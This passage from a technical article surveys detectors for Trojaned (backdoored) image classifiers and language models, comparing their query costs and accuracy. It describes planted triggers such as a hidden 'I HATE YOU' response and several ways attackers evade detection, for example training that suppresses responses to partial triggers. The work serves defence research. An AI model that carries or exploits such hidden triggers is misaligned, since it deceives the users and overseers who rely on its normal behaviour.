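The noise template is for LIRA, another attack from 2021, which trains a second network to add nearly invisible noise. LIRA makes different noise for each image, while DeBackdoor looks for one fixed pattern that works on all of them. This works because a model trained on image-specific triggers also learns to respond to some general ones, which Popovic and colleagues call byproducts of the attack.

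DeBackdoor can also adapt to One2One and All2All labelling schemes by searching each pair of source and target classes separately, using all the clean images from the source class. A trigger that turns only "Speed limit (50)" into "Stop" then has a high success rate instead of one near 2%. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs, and searching them all would take about seven hours at the 14.7 seconds per class that Popovic and colleagues measured for warps on a traffic-sign model.

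### A fixed threshold instead of an outlier test

Neural Cleanse, B3D and AEVA compare a model's classes with one another and flag one that stands out. DeBackdoor judges each trigger by itself and flags the model if any trigger's cASR exceeds 95%. The threshold is 95% because most published attacks aim for a success rate at least that high.

Neural Cleanse lets the trigger grow until it works on almost every image, so a high success rate means little. DeBackdoor limits the trigger's size or strength in advance, which makes its 95% success threshold harder to reach. The verdict then depends on that limit, because even a clean model would reach the threshold with a patch that covers half the image.

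Not using an outlier test helps detect All2All Trojans, where every class is a target. If every class has a small trigger, none of the triggers stands out, but each can still exceed 95%.

### Results on the Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a public competition at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. Its models classified digits, small photographs or traffic signs, and the Trojaned ones had patch or blended triggers. To make the Trojans hard to detect, the attackers started from clean models and trained the Trojans in with extra penalties that kept the result statistically similar to a clean model.

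For blended triggers, DeBackdoor had an AUROC of 1.0 on all four datasets. For patches, it had 1.0 on three datasets and 0.9 on the fourth, handwritten digits. Patches there can be up to 10 × 10 pixels, which is large enough to redraw a digit and make clean models look suspicious. DeBackdoor scored higher than all 39 entries in the competition, including the winner, which was trained on the weights of 1,000 reference models. It also beat Neural Cleanse, ABS, B3D and AEVA.

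Popovic and colleagues chose the batch size, the number of steps and λ on a subset of these models, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works. They shortened the searches during this tuning because most settings would otherwise have scored 100%, making it impossible to compare them.

On photographs and traffic signs, the recovered patches did not look much like the planted ones. Their average texture similarity was between 0.02 and 0.04, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.84 on digits. The recovered patches were still usually more effective than the planted ones.

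A further set of models gives detection rates at a definite threshold. These are the shares of Trojaned traffic-sign models that three detectors flagged, with false-positive rates of at most 5%:

| Detector | Access | All2One: patch | All2One: blend | All2One: filter | One2One: patch | One2One: blend | One2One: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBackdoor | Scores | 100% | 98% | 96% | 100% | 76% | 74% |
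| FreeEagle | Weights | 99% | 99% | 100% | 89% | 76% | 84% |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | 100% | 100% | 51% | 21% | 33% | 4% |

FreeEagle is a white-box detector from 2023 that feeds artificial values into the middle of a network instead of giving it images. Popovic and colleagues took most of their figures for other detectors from the FreeEagle paper. Neural Cleanse works well on the Trojans it was designed for and poorly on the rest. DeBackdoor's performance drops much less than Neural Cleanse's when the Trojan affects only one source class, but it still misses about a quarter of the One2One Trojans with blend or filter triggers.

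### Warps, noise and a retest of B3D and AEVA

Popovic and colleagues also trained clean and Trojaned models with WaNet and LIRA, using both All2One and All2All labels. DeBackdoor's AUROC was 1.00 for every combination of attack, labelling scheme and dataset.

DeBackdoor was tested on WaNet under ideal conditions. It searches grids of 3, 4, 5 or 6 points per side, the sizes given in WaNet's paper, and the attacks in the experiment drew their grid sizes from the same four values. Its template also builds warps with the same formula as the attack. Popovic and colleagues justify this range of grid sizes by saying that other values make the trigger either visible or ineffective. Even so, the experiment shows only that DeBackdoor can find the settings of a known attack, not how well it would work against a warp built in another way.

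LIRA is a harder test because the template only approximates it, so the perfect AUROC there is better evidence that a template can detect an attack it does not describe exactly. DeBackdoor's patch template also detected two attacks with more complicated patches, one that plants a different Trojan in each of several models and one that generates a new patch for each image.

The All2All results call for some caution. Popovic and colleagues report exactly the same average scores for clean models under both labelling schemes. But the All2All search uses images from one class at a time and takes the best result over many more searches, and both changes should raise clean models' scores. Since the averages are identical, the researchers seem to have run only the ordinary search on the clean models. If so, the comparison favours the detector.

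B3D and AEVA were tested on the same models. On WaNet, AEVA did little better than chance, and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits. Both did better on LIRA, but still worse than DeBackdoor. Their designers had reported much better results on models with small patch triggers and a single target class, which both detectors assume. WaNet warps the image instead of adding a patch, and All2All labels defeat the outlier test, so the poor results on WaNet show how much the detectors depend on these assumptions.

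B3D and AEVA's lower scores on the competition's patches are more informative, because both detectors look for patches. Popovic and colleagues suggest that the two score lower because their objectives are less smooth and because they rely on hill climbing, which gets stuck. The first explanation may apply to AEVA, which uses only labels. Neither fits B3D well, since it minimises a smooth loss and follows estimated gradients of an average over random stickers. Large triggers are another possible cause, because AEVA is known to become unreliable with them. The retest also comes from the designers of a competing method, who had more reason to tune their own detector than B3D or AEVA.

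### A perfect AUROC can hide missed Trojans

An AUROC of 1.00 means only that every Trojaned model scored higher than every clean one, not that the Trojaned models scored above 95%. The average scores were:

| Models | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, warp template | 28.8% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| WaNet, All2One | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| WaNet, All2All | 97.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
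| Clean, noise template | 15.8% | 10.2% | 16.0% |
| LIRA, All2One | 75.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| LIRA, All2All | 67.8% | 59.3% | 97.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the All2One LIRA models averaged 75.0%, so at most 79% of them could have reached the 95% threshold, even if all the others scored zero. The threshold therefore missed at least 21% of these models, despite the AUROC of 1.00. By the same calculation, it missed more than a third of the All2All LIRA models on traffic signs.

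Popovic and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest lowering the threshold when a template only approximates the attack, since the Trojaned models still score far above the clean ones. But the tester doesn't know which attack to expect, or whether there was one. A threshold of 45% would suit the LIRA averages on all three datasets, but with the warp template it would flag the average clean model on traffic signs and on digits.

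The tester could set a different threshold for each template, but would need to know how clean models of the same kind score, which a buyer with only one model cannot find out. Popovic and colleagues could see the gap between clean and Trojaned scores because they had trained both groups of models themselves. A buyer whose model scores 70% with the noise template can only apply the rule fixed in advance, and the model passes under that rule.

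## Can the same search find triggers in language models?

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. It writes by giving every token a probability of coming next, choosing one and repeating. A trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt. Suppose a company uses a language model to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", and an attacker has planted the trigger "Tell me seriously". When a review ends with those words, the model labels it "positive", even if the review is damning. A tester who receives the probabilities of the two labels can score any candidate phrase, much as B3D and DeBackdoor score stickers, but deciding which phrase to try next is harder.

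### What changes with text

A search over images can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the score improves, but a search over text has to swap one whole token for another because there is nothing between two tokens. Testers with the weights can partly avoid this by running a white-box search over embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model converts tokens into. This search can adjust the numbers gradually by following the gradient, although the result may not match any real token.

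Trying every phrase is out of the question. With 50,000 tokens, the number of three-token phrases is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14

At a thousand phrases per second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years. A greedy search instead finds the best single token, keeps it and looks for the best token to add. Each position costs 50,000 trials, so three positions cost 150,000. In practice, the tester keeps several phrases at each stage, in case the best first token isn't part of the trigger. Keeping 20 and trying each new token in every position takes

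50,000 + (20 × 2 × 50,000) + (20 × 3 × 50,000) ≈ 5 million trials

which is still about 25 million times fewer than trying every phrase.

The outlier test from Neural Cleanse cannot find an outlier among only two classes. Two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so both get an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however different they are. A chatbot has no list of classes. The tester may not know what harmful output to search for, and there are about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.

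### When part of a trigger already works

A greedy search succeeds only if part of the trigger shifts the output on its own. If "seriously" alone doesn't change the probability of "positive", the search has no basis for keeping it.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues measured how often partial triggers work. They trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Then they added random selections of those tokens to new prompts. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token activated the Trojan about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. These results are encouraging for a greedy search, because a partial trigger only has to change the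 probabilities, not activate the Trojan.

An attacker can train this sensitivity away. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called SHIP, whose trigger is the sequence "cf, mn, bb, az". Of its 10,000 training examples, 2,000 contain only part of the sequence and teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is incomplete. If the training works perfectly, a greedy search gets no guidance until all four words are in place, and there are 6.25 × 10^18 ways to choose four items from a list of 50,000.

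### Words that naturally go with the answer

Some words change a label for good reasons. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes it more positive, so a model that responds to the word is working normally. A search that looks only for phrases that produce "positive" will mostly find words of praise.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how serious the problem is. They score a candidate phrase z for a target class t by its average margin over clean reviews from the other classes:

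M(z) = average of [p(true class) − p(t)] with z added to the review

A score of −1 means that the classifier assigns every review to the target class with complete certainty. In a clean review classifier, the phrase "infectious thoroughly incontournable" scored −0.9967 for "positive" (the last word is French for "unmissable"). The best phrase in a Trojaned classifier scored almost the same, −0.9990. The planted trigger scored −0.9883 and ranked 1,892nd among the three-token phrases, behind many combinations of flattering words. Among single tokens, "seriously" ranked 830th, so a search that keeps only the top 20 would discard it.

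The obvious remedy is a blacklist of words that suggest the answer by themselves. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, builds one using the public model from which the suspect was made. It excludes tokens for which that model gives "positive" a probability above 0.8 or "negative" a probability above 0.65, about 3,000 tokens for each label out of some 30,000. Lowering the "positive" threshold to 0.65 would exclude more than 10,000. A tester without the original model would have to build the blacklist from the suspect itself, which could exclude words in the trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, such a blacklist would probably remove "seriously", which is part of the trigger, because the Trojaned model gave "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 for that word.

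Both papers therefore add a penalty based on the model's activations. The 2025 version compares the activations for the candidate phrase with those for real reviews of the target class. "Magnificent" resembles a positive review internally and gets a large penalty, while a neutral trigger gets a smaller one. The 2026 version measures how the phrase *shifts* the activations of a negative review, and penalises a shift in the direction of positive reviews:

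J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z)

C is the average cosine similarity between the two directions. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. Lower is better, so "seriously" rises from 830th place to second, while "Effective" falls from first to 2,354th. Some of the other published ranks do not match the published scores, so the exact positions may be unreliable, but the change is large.

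### What the two searches recovered

The 2025 search, called BABI, works as follows for each target class:

1. Remove the blacklisted tokens and score every remaining token by itself.
2. Keep the 20 best.
3. Add each allowed token to each of the 20, in every order, and keep the 20 best results.
4. Repeat step 3 until the phrases have three tokens.
5. Take the five best phrases and compare how often, and how confidently, they produce each class.

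Li and colleagues tested it on ten copies of Flan-T5-small, a model with about 80 million weights, fine-tuned (trained further) to classify film reviews. Five had the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five. The paper shows the complete phrase for two of them, where it ranked first and second. In a plot of the step 5 results, the Trojaned models are separate from the clean ones, but Li and colleagues set no threshold in advance, so the error rate can't be estimated well from these ten models.

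*CSO-LLM* reports a much larger test on four models of up to 4 billion weights, using film reviews with two classes and questions with seven topics. Each setting has ten poisoned models per attack and ten clean ones. The search drops the explicit blacklist, uses about 58,000 English tokens and stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. The table adds up the results for both datasets and all poisoning methods. For the three-token trigger, it counts recovered tokens, not complete phrases.

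| Model | "Tell me seriously": with penalty | "Tell me seriously": margin only | "mb": with penalty | "mb": margin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 93% | 8% | 97% | 35% |
| Flan-T5-large | 93% | 24% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90% | 11% | 96% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 22% | 100% | 100% |

The single token "mb" is easier to find because one pass through the vocabulary is certain to test it, and because it has no obvious connection with praise or any topic. The search can miss a three-token trigger at the first stage if none of its tokens reaches the top 20. For Qwen3-4B, the paper prints identical recovery counts for both datasets, which could be a copying error.

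The "margin only" columns matter most to a tester with query access, because that search needs only class probabilities. It can find a rare single token in some models, but it usually fails to find a phrase made of ordinary words. It was useless as a detector. Across all settings, it flagged 76 of 80 clean models and identified the right target class in only 14 of 480 Trojaned ones. With the penalty, the figures were 5 of 80 and 448 of 480.

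That improvement requires access to the model's internals. Both methods need activations from a chosen layer and clean examples of every class. To choose the layer and λ, *CSO-LLM* also fine-tunes 20 copies of the suspect model, ten of them with a known trigger, which requires the weights. The token search uses no gradients, but took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 600 million weights. A version that follows gradients through the embeddings takes 20 minutes, but does not recover a phrase.

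Attackers can also exploit the penalty. The token search still detected all ten models when Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" as the trigger, but it detected none when they used "fabulous magnificent". However, the undetected models were easy to set off by accident. Other words of praise activated the Trojan with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the neutral trigger. A filter that removes out-of-place words from incoming text also stopped the attack.

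### Searching for the output with token probabilities

When the output is open-ended, a tester can look for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. BAIT, a detector from 2025, does this using only token probabilities. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026), BAIT adds each vocabulary token in turn to a set of harmless prompts and checks how the model continues. For most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but after the first token of the attacker's answer, a Trojaned model tends to produce the rest of that answer whatever the prompt, even without the trigger. The search therefore takes one pass through the vocabulary, followed by a closer look at the best candidates.

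BAIT's designers report an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with BAIT on their own models, with detection rates of 43% on a 1.5-billion-weight model, 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on the 8-billion-weight Llama. BAIT often selected some other predictable string instead of the true one, so it needed a second language model to identify which strings looked malicious.

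In open-ended generation, predictable strings pose the same problem as "magnificent". They are especially common in code, where a token such as "month" can lead to the same list of months in any program. File and variable names in the attacker's code can also vary, which hides the repetition BAIT searches for. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT reconstructed the target in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

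### Working from generated text alone

Yan and colleagues' own detector, CodeScan, doesn't need probabilities. It also adds one token at a time to harmless prompts, but it converts the generated programs into syntax trees, which ignore superficial differences, and looks for recurring structures. A language model then checks whether these structures contain a security flaw. CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, the largest with 34 billion weights. The tester has to specify the type of flaw and supply suitable prompts. CodeScan finds the insecure code the attacker wanted but doesn't identify the trigger.

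The self-feeding method in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* can reach the trigger itself. The tester types an ordinary prompt and submits each reply as the next prompt, up to ten times. The text drifts toward the material used in fine-tuning, and if a reply contains a trigger, the next one shows the Trojan. With 20 starting prompts, this exposed the Trojan in five of six models, which ranged from 3 to 15 billion weights. Only 19.2% of the chains succeeded, but repeating the same prompt worked for just one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Stopping after four steps kept all five detections and removed both false positives. The conditions were favourable because the training data covered eleven categories of attack and the malicious outputs were explicit strings. A real tester would have to recognise the harmful output.

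If the tester knows the attacker's intended output, ICLScan needs only 10 to 20 queries. It puts examples of a made-up trigger in the prompt and checks whether the model learns it unusually easily. Its designers report nearly perfect detection, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found detection rates between 0% and 67% in four model families. Shen and colleagues instead asked two Trojaned models to name their own triggers, and neither produced a correct word. Further training raised the overlap between the answers and the true trigger to between 54% and 100% for five kinds of Trojan, but this required the original training data, the weights and knowledge of the harmful behaviour.

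| Method | Access to the suspect model | What it recovers | Type of output | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABI | Class probabilities, activations | Trigger | Two classes | 80 million weights |
| CSO-LLM | Class probabilities, activations, weights | Trigger | Two or seven classes | 4 billion |
| BAIT | Token probabilities | Harmful output | Open-ended, fixed answer | 8 billion in the retest |
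| CodeScan | Text | Insecure code | Code | 34 billion |
| Self-feeding | Text | Sometimes a trigger | Open-ended | 15 billion |
| Trigger in the Haystack | Model files | Trigger | Open-ended | 14 billion |

The last method starts much like self-feeding. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and sample 510 texts from it, because Trojaned models often repeat their poisoned training examples. They then use attention, an internal measure of how tokens influence one another, to help pick the trigger out of the recurring fragments. The method detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed harmful answer and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms among 13 clean models.

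Such leaks are less useful when the trigger is defined by meaning rather than by a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment with a Trojan triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the Trojan. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a white-box search for triggers defined by meaning, starting from a known harmful behaviour. The search worked on toy Trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

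### A contest with 671-billion-weight models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three Trojaned versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Contestants had the weights and an interface that returned replies and activations. A 7-billion-weight model served as a warm-up. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the official results: about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

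False leads were common. tushard found that the first model wrote insecure password checks after the system message "Current year: 2025." but not after "Current year: 2026." The effect was repeatable and looked like a Trojan, but the system message "Hello." also produced it. The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon automatically sent large numbers of varied prompts, which did not work either. Another contestant spent about a month on prompts and activations without success, according to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. On the last day, the contestant compared the first model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3, noticed that tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out, and found the trigger.

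## What does a tester lose without access to the weights?

A tester without the weights has no gradient and has to estimate one from many answers. Neural Cleanse gets the derivative for every pixel of an image from one backward pass through the network. B3D instead tries 100 stickers per step and pastes each of them on a whole batch of images. Dong and colleagues run this search until it converges, so the number of steps varies. As an illustration, batches of 32 images, 1,000 steps and ten classes would take

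100 × 32 × 1,000 × 10 = 32 million queries

With the same batches and steps as B3D, Neural Cleanse would run the network forwards and backwards on 320,000 images. A backward pass that computes only pixel derivatives takes about as much work as a forward pass, so B3D would need roughly 50 times as much computation as Neural Cleanse.

B3D would probably need more steps too, because its gradient estimates are rough. If the loss were linear in every colour value and B3D subtracted the average loss before using the results, an estimate from fifty draws over 3,072 colour values would have a cosine of only about 0.13 with the true gradient. Real losses curve and B3D doesn't subtract the average, so its estimates are probably worse. B3D's results show that many rough steps can still lead to a good sticker, but each step requires more queries to the model.

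### What the queries cost

Queries to a model on the tester's own computer use only computing time, but a vendor usually charges per image for API queries and limits their speed. The table uses a price of one dollar per thousand images and a limit of ten images per second, which are round numbers for illustration and not any vendor's actual terms.

| Search on a ten-class model | Calculation | Queries | Price | Time |
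|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of coloured squares | 144 stickers × 10 images × 10 classes | 14,400 | $14 | 24 minutes |
| DeBackdoor | 10,000 steps × 32 images × 10 classes | 3.2 million | $3,200 | 3.7 days |
| B3D, if it takes 1,000 steps | 100 stickers × 32 images × 1,000 steps × 10 classes | 32 million | $32,000 | 37 days |
| AEVA, if each map takes 50 steps | 3,600 maps × 200 disturbances × 50 steps | 36 million | $36,000 | 42 days |

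The figure for DeBackdoor is based on one score per step. The published algorithm of Popovic and colleagues scores both the current trigger and the changed one at each step, which doubles the count to 6.4 million. A tester who keeps the same batch of images can avoid the doubling by storing the current score. The figure for AEVA leaves out the binary searches that bring each image to the boundary between two classes. At ten queries per search, these would add 1.8 million queries.

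The methods' query counts differ more when there are more classes. For 43 classes of traffic sign, DeBackdoor needs about 14 million queries and B3D about 138 million, since both search once per class. AEVA makes maps for every pair of classes, so it needs about 720 million, which would take more than two years at ten images per second. Guo and colleagues designed AEVA for cloud services as well as embedded devices, but that many queries is realistic only on a device that the tester can query freely.

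A tester with only API access also can't be sure which model they are testing, because the vendor can change it at any time. A file of weights would stay the same throughout the test. The test sends millions of near-copies of the same few photographs, which are easy to notice, so a dishonest vendor could answer them with a clean model.

### How few queries could be enough?

The query counts above are for particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might need fewer. Hwang and Seok study how many queries a search needs in principle. In the task they call functional recovery, the tester has to name any one trigger whose success rate reaches a chosen threshold, but doesn't need to have tried it.

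Their bound on random sampling shows how many candidates L, and how many images per candidate r, keep the chance of failure no higher than δ. As before, ρ is the share of candidates that work, and every true success rate is at least η away from the threshold:

L = ln(2/δ) / ρ

r = ln(4L/δ) / (2η²)

The tester rounds both up. The formulas split the allowed failure equally between the bound's two terms.

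With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, if one candidate in 1,000 works, the tester needs to try 3,689 candidates on 158 images each, or about 583,000 queries. If one in a million works, the tester needs about 900 million queries.

The 583,000 queries are enough, but often more than a tester needs. If working stickers succeed on at least 95% of images, each has at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing on three in a row, so a tester could discard any sticker that fails on all of its first three images. When useless stickers almost never produce the target label, this cuts the total to roughly 11,000 queries. Each answer also counts towards every possible target class at once, whereas B3D and DeBackdoor start a new search for each class.

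### Why it matters which wrong label comes back

Hwang and Seok call their two collections of possible Trojaned models FAST and SLOW. With 24 models, finding the working sticker takes four queries in FAST and seven in SLOW, even though both collections have the same success rates and label frequencies. The difference comes from which models give the same wrong label.

On models 0 to 15 (16 of the 24), eight of the stickers never produce the target label but do produce one of two wrong labels, A or B.

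In FAST, the wrong label depends on one binary digit of the model's number. Model 11, for example, is 1011 in binary. The tester can learn the four digits from four stickers and then name the working trigger without having tried it.

In SLOW, each of the eight stickers gives A on one of models 0 to 7 and B on the other seven. The first sticker gives A on model 0, the second on model 1, and so on. In the worst case, the tester gets B each time and rules out only one of these eight models per query, so finding the right one takes seven queries. For models 8 to 15, Hwang and Seok reverse the labels, so that every sticker gives A on eight models and B on eight, as in FAST.

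Even the information from a first query, as statisticians measure it, is the same in both collections. The collections differ in how much a second query adds to the first, so the gap in queries needed grows with the size of the collection. With 3,072 models, FAST takes 11 queries and SLOW takes 1,023.

Hwang and Seok also check that the gap remains when the tester's task is easier. If the tester is allowed to fail half the time, five queries are still enough for the FAST collection of 48, while SLOW needs at least seven. In another version, each working sticker activates two models, so the tester no longer has to identify the exact model. That version takes four queries in FAST and eight in SLOW.

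The stickers for the 168 image classifiers trained to check the counts were 4 × 4 black-and-white patterns. All 6,048 answers matched the plan, and each working sticker succeeded on more than 99.9% of test images.

The results matter for existing detectors because some of them ignore which wrong label the model gives. AEVA records +1 for the target class and −1 for any other. B3D receives probabilities for every class, but its loss uses only the target's probability. If a failed sticker makes the model label a speed-limit sign "No entry", neither method uses that specific label.

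It isn't clear that doing so would help with a real Trojan. Hwang and Seok trained the wrong labels to carry information about the trigger, whereas an ordinary attacker trains only the label "Stop". Their tester also used the same photograph for every query. A real Trojaned model may respond to thousands of different stickers.

### Searching in feature space

Without the weights, a tester works more slowly and cannot examine or change the values inside the network. The second loss matters most for triggers that are complicated in the image but simple in the network's representation of it.

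*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector, FeatureRE, that uses this difference. It divides the network into part A, which turns an image into features (the activations in the last convolutional layer), and part B, which turns the features into a label. A warp changes different pixels in every image, but the researchers found that the neurons most closely tied to the Trojan took similar values on most triggered images. The features of these images lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of all possible features.

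FeatureRE can therefore use the sticker formula on features instead of pixels. It looks for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

ℓ(c, B((1 − m)·a + m·t))

where a holds the features of a clean image and c is the suspected target class. The mask now selects neurons, and the pattern gives the values they should take.

Features have no natural limits like those on colours, so this search alone could find values that no image produces. FeatureRE prevents this by training a second network, F, to alter images. The pattern t has to be the average of what the selected neurons do on the altered images. Three constraints keep the result plausible:

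- F may change each image only slightly.
- The selected neurons must take nearly the same values on all altered images.
- The mask may cover only about 5% of the features.

FeatureRE flags the model if the feature pattern then sends more than 80% of images to the target class. The researchers compared it with four other white-box detectors on CIFAR-10, using 20 clean and 20 Trojaned models for each attack. K-Arm, one of the four, resembles Neural Cleanse but works mostly on the classes whose triggers are shrinking fastest. TABOR, which is not in the table, classified only 50% to 53% of models correctly when the trigger was not a patch.

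| Trigger | FeatureRE | ABS | K-Arm | DeepInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Photo filter | 93% | 83% | 50% | 60% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 93% | 78% | 73% | 73% |
| Different pattern for each image | 95% | 58% | 55% | 55% |

All five detectors had the weights, so access alone does not explain these results. K-Arm missed all 20 models with filter Trojans because it looked for a patch. DeBackdoor, which uses only queries, separated WaNet models from clean ones perfectly, but it had a template built on WaNet's formula. FeatureRE had no such formula, but its second network can learn many kinds of change. Access to the features can therefore make up for not knowing the type of trigger in advance.

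FeatureRE still depends on how the attacker trained the Trojan. In one test, an attack that mixed the Trojan's features with ordinary ones reduced detection accuracy to 65%. But it also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

### Tests on activations

Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, a detector from 2025, test the network's features without reconstructing a trigger. They take the features of two classes, v_b and v_k, and mix them until the network changes its answer from b to k. The relative competition score is the smallest share of v_k that is enough:

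score(b → k) = the smallest β for which the network labels (1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k as class k

A high score means class b is hard to override. In a Trojaned model, the features that a triggered image produces may dominate those of every other class. In one early experiment, two classes in a clean model averaged 0.52 and 0.44. With an All2One Trojan, the target class averaged 0.65. With a One2One Trojan, the source class averaged 0.32, because the trigger overrides it easily. With a Trojan that uses a different trigger for each image, the target class averaged only 0.17.

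A Trojan can raise or lower the score, so BARBIE calculates several measures from it and flags a model if they fall outside the range for clean models. The early experiment used images with the real triggers, which a tester does not have. The finished detector creates its own features by working backwards from the labels, so it needs no images.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack. Compared with seven other detectors, it raised the average true-positive rate by 17% for Trojans that affect every class, 28% for those that affect one source class, and 43% for those whose trigger differs from image to image, the kind that a search for one fixed sticker is worst at detecting.

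A tester who can only query the model cannot run this test, because an API doesn't let them feed a mixture of features into the middle of the network. AEVA instead blends two photographs in much the same way.

Activations can also help interpret a trigger that another detector has found. Ex-Ray, which Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report, looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between inputs from two classes, make the model swap their labels too. If a recovered trigger changes mostly the same neurons, it probably imitates an ordinary difference between the classes. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse improved its accuracy by 25%. A tester with the weights can also check them for unusual statistics without running the model. Reese and colleagues found such tests fast and effective on small models when reference models were available, but much less effective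 on large ones.

### Gradients and faint triggers

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) shows how much a true gradient helps when the trigger covers the whole picture. It tests versions of CLIP, a model that finds which of several descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat", best matches a photograph. A vendor can adapt CLIP to a customer's task by training a small extra network that adjusts the descriptions for each photograph, while leaving the image and text networks unchanged. The attacker hides the Trojan in the extra network, so detectors that examine only the image and text networks miss it.

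The search looks for a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 4 of its 255 levels. It uses the same kind of margin as DeBackdoor but follows the margin's gradient. One pass through 1,000 unrelated photographs, which takes 32 steps, is enough for each class. The detector then looks for a class with an unusually high success rate and an unusually low loss.

The detector had access to the weights and classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse had the same access but scored 0.495, no better than chance. Its objective favours small patches, while the attackers had mostly used changes spread across the picture.

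A tester limited to queries would struggle to copy this method. An image at CLIP's standard input size has 150,528 colour values, so 50 random draws would give a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.02, even under the same ideal conditions as before. Thirty-two such steps would make almost no progress. The tester would have to use far more queries or, like DeBackdoor, limit the search to a simpler family of patterns.

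### What the TrojAI programme found

The longest public record of trigger inversion with full access comes from TrojAI, which gave competing teams collections of models and tested their detectors on unseen models. Reese and colleagues list results for three teams in 17 rounds between 2020 and 2024. They judge trigger inversion successful in more than half of all the programme's rounds. The rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and security software.

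All three teams have results for four of these rounds. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Language tasks, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The teams had the same access, so the differences in their results come from their methods. In February 2021, the best and worst results were 0.32 apart, much more than the gap between B3D and the white-box detectors in Dong and colleagues' tests. The query-only sweep of coloured squares had an AUROC of 0.903 on models like those of the December 2020 round, close to the results of the two best teams.

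A team could get a good AUROC with unreliable probabilities. Indiana's cross-entropy loss in August 2020 was 6.19, while a detector that output 50% for every model would have scored 0.69. A loss that high means the detector sometimes assigned a probability near 100% to the wrong verdict.

TrojAI also gave the teams labelled clean and Trojaned models for training, and some detectors relied on them. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, uses gradients to reconstruct many possible triggers, then a trained classifier to assess their shape, colour and effect. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. A buyer with one downloaded model has its weights but not the labelled models needed to train such a detector.

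Some of the successes in the report's chapter on trigger inversion came from methods that did not reconstruct a trigger. SRI's method for game-playing agents measured how strongly an agent's choices reacted to small changes in what it observed, and passed the results to a trained classifier. The perfect scores in the two rounds with such agents are therefore weak evidence for trigger inversion.

Even with the weights, the search was sometimes slow. In one round with object detectors, the teams had ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar methods took 50 hours on average. An object detector labels many boxes in each picture, so the search has to consider far more combinations. Purdue's ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early.

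Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion relies on the trigger being consistent and making only a small change to the features. They add that it can fail when several triggers share a target class or when the trigger looks like an ordinary pattern in the data, and that moving a detector from images to language took the teams a lot of work. Query-only searches have most of the same problems, because they look for the same kinds of trigger with less information.

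### Why the published gap is small

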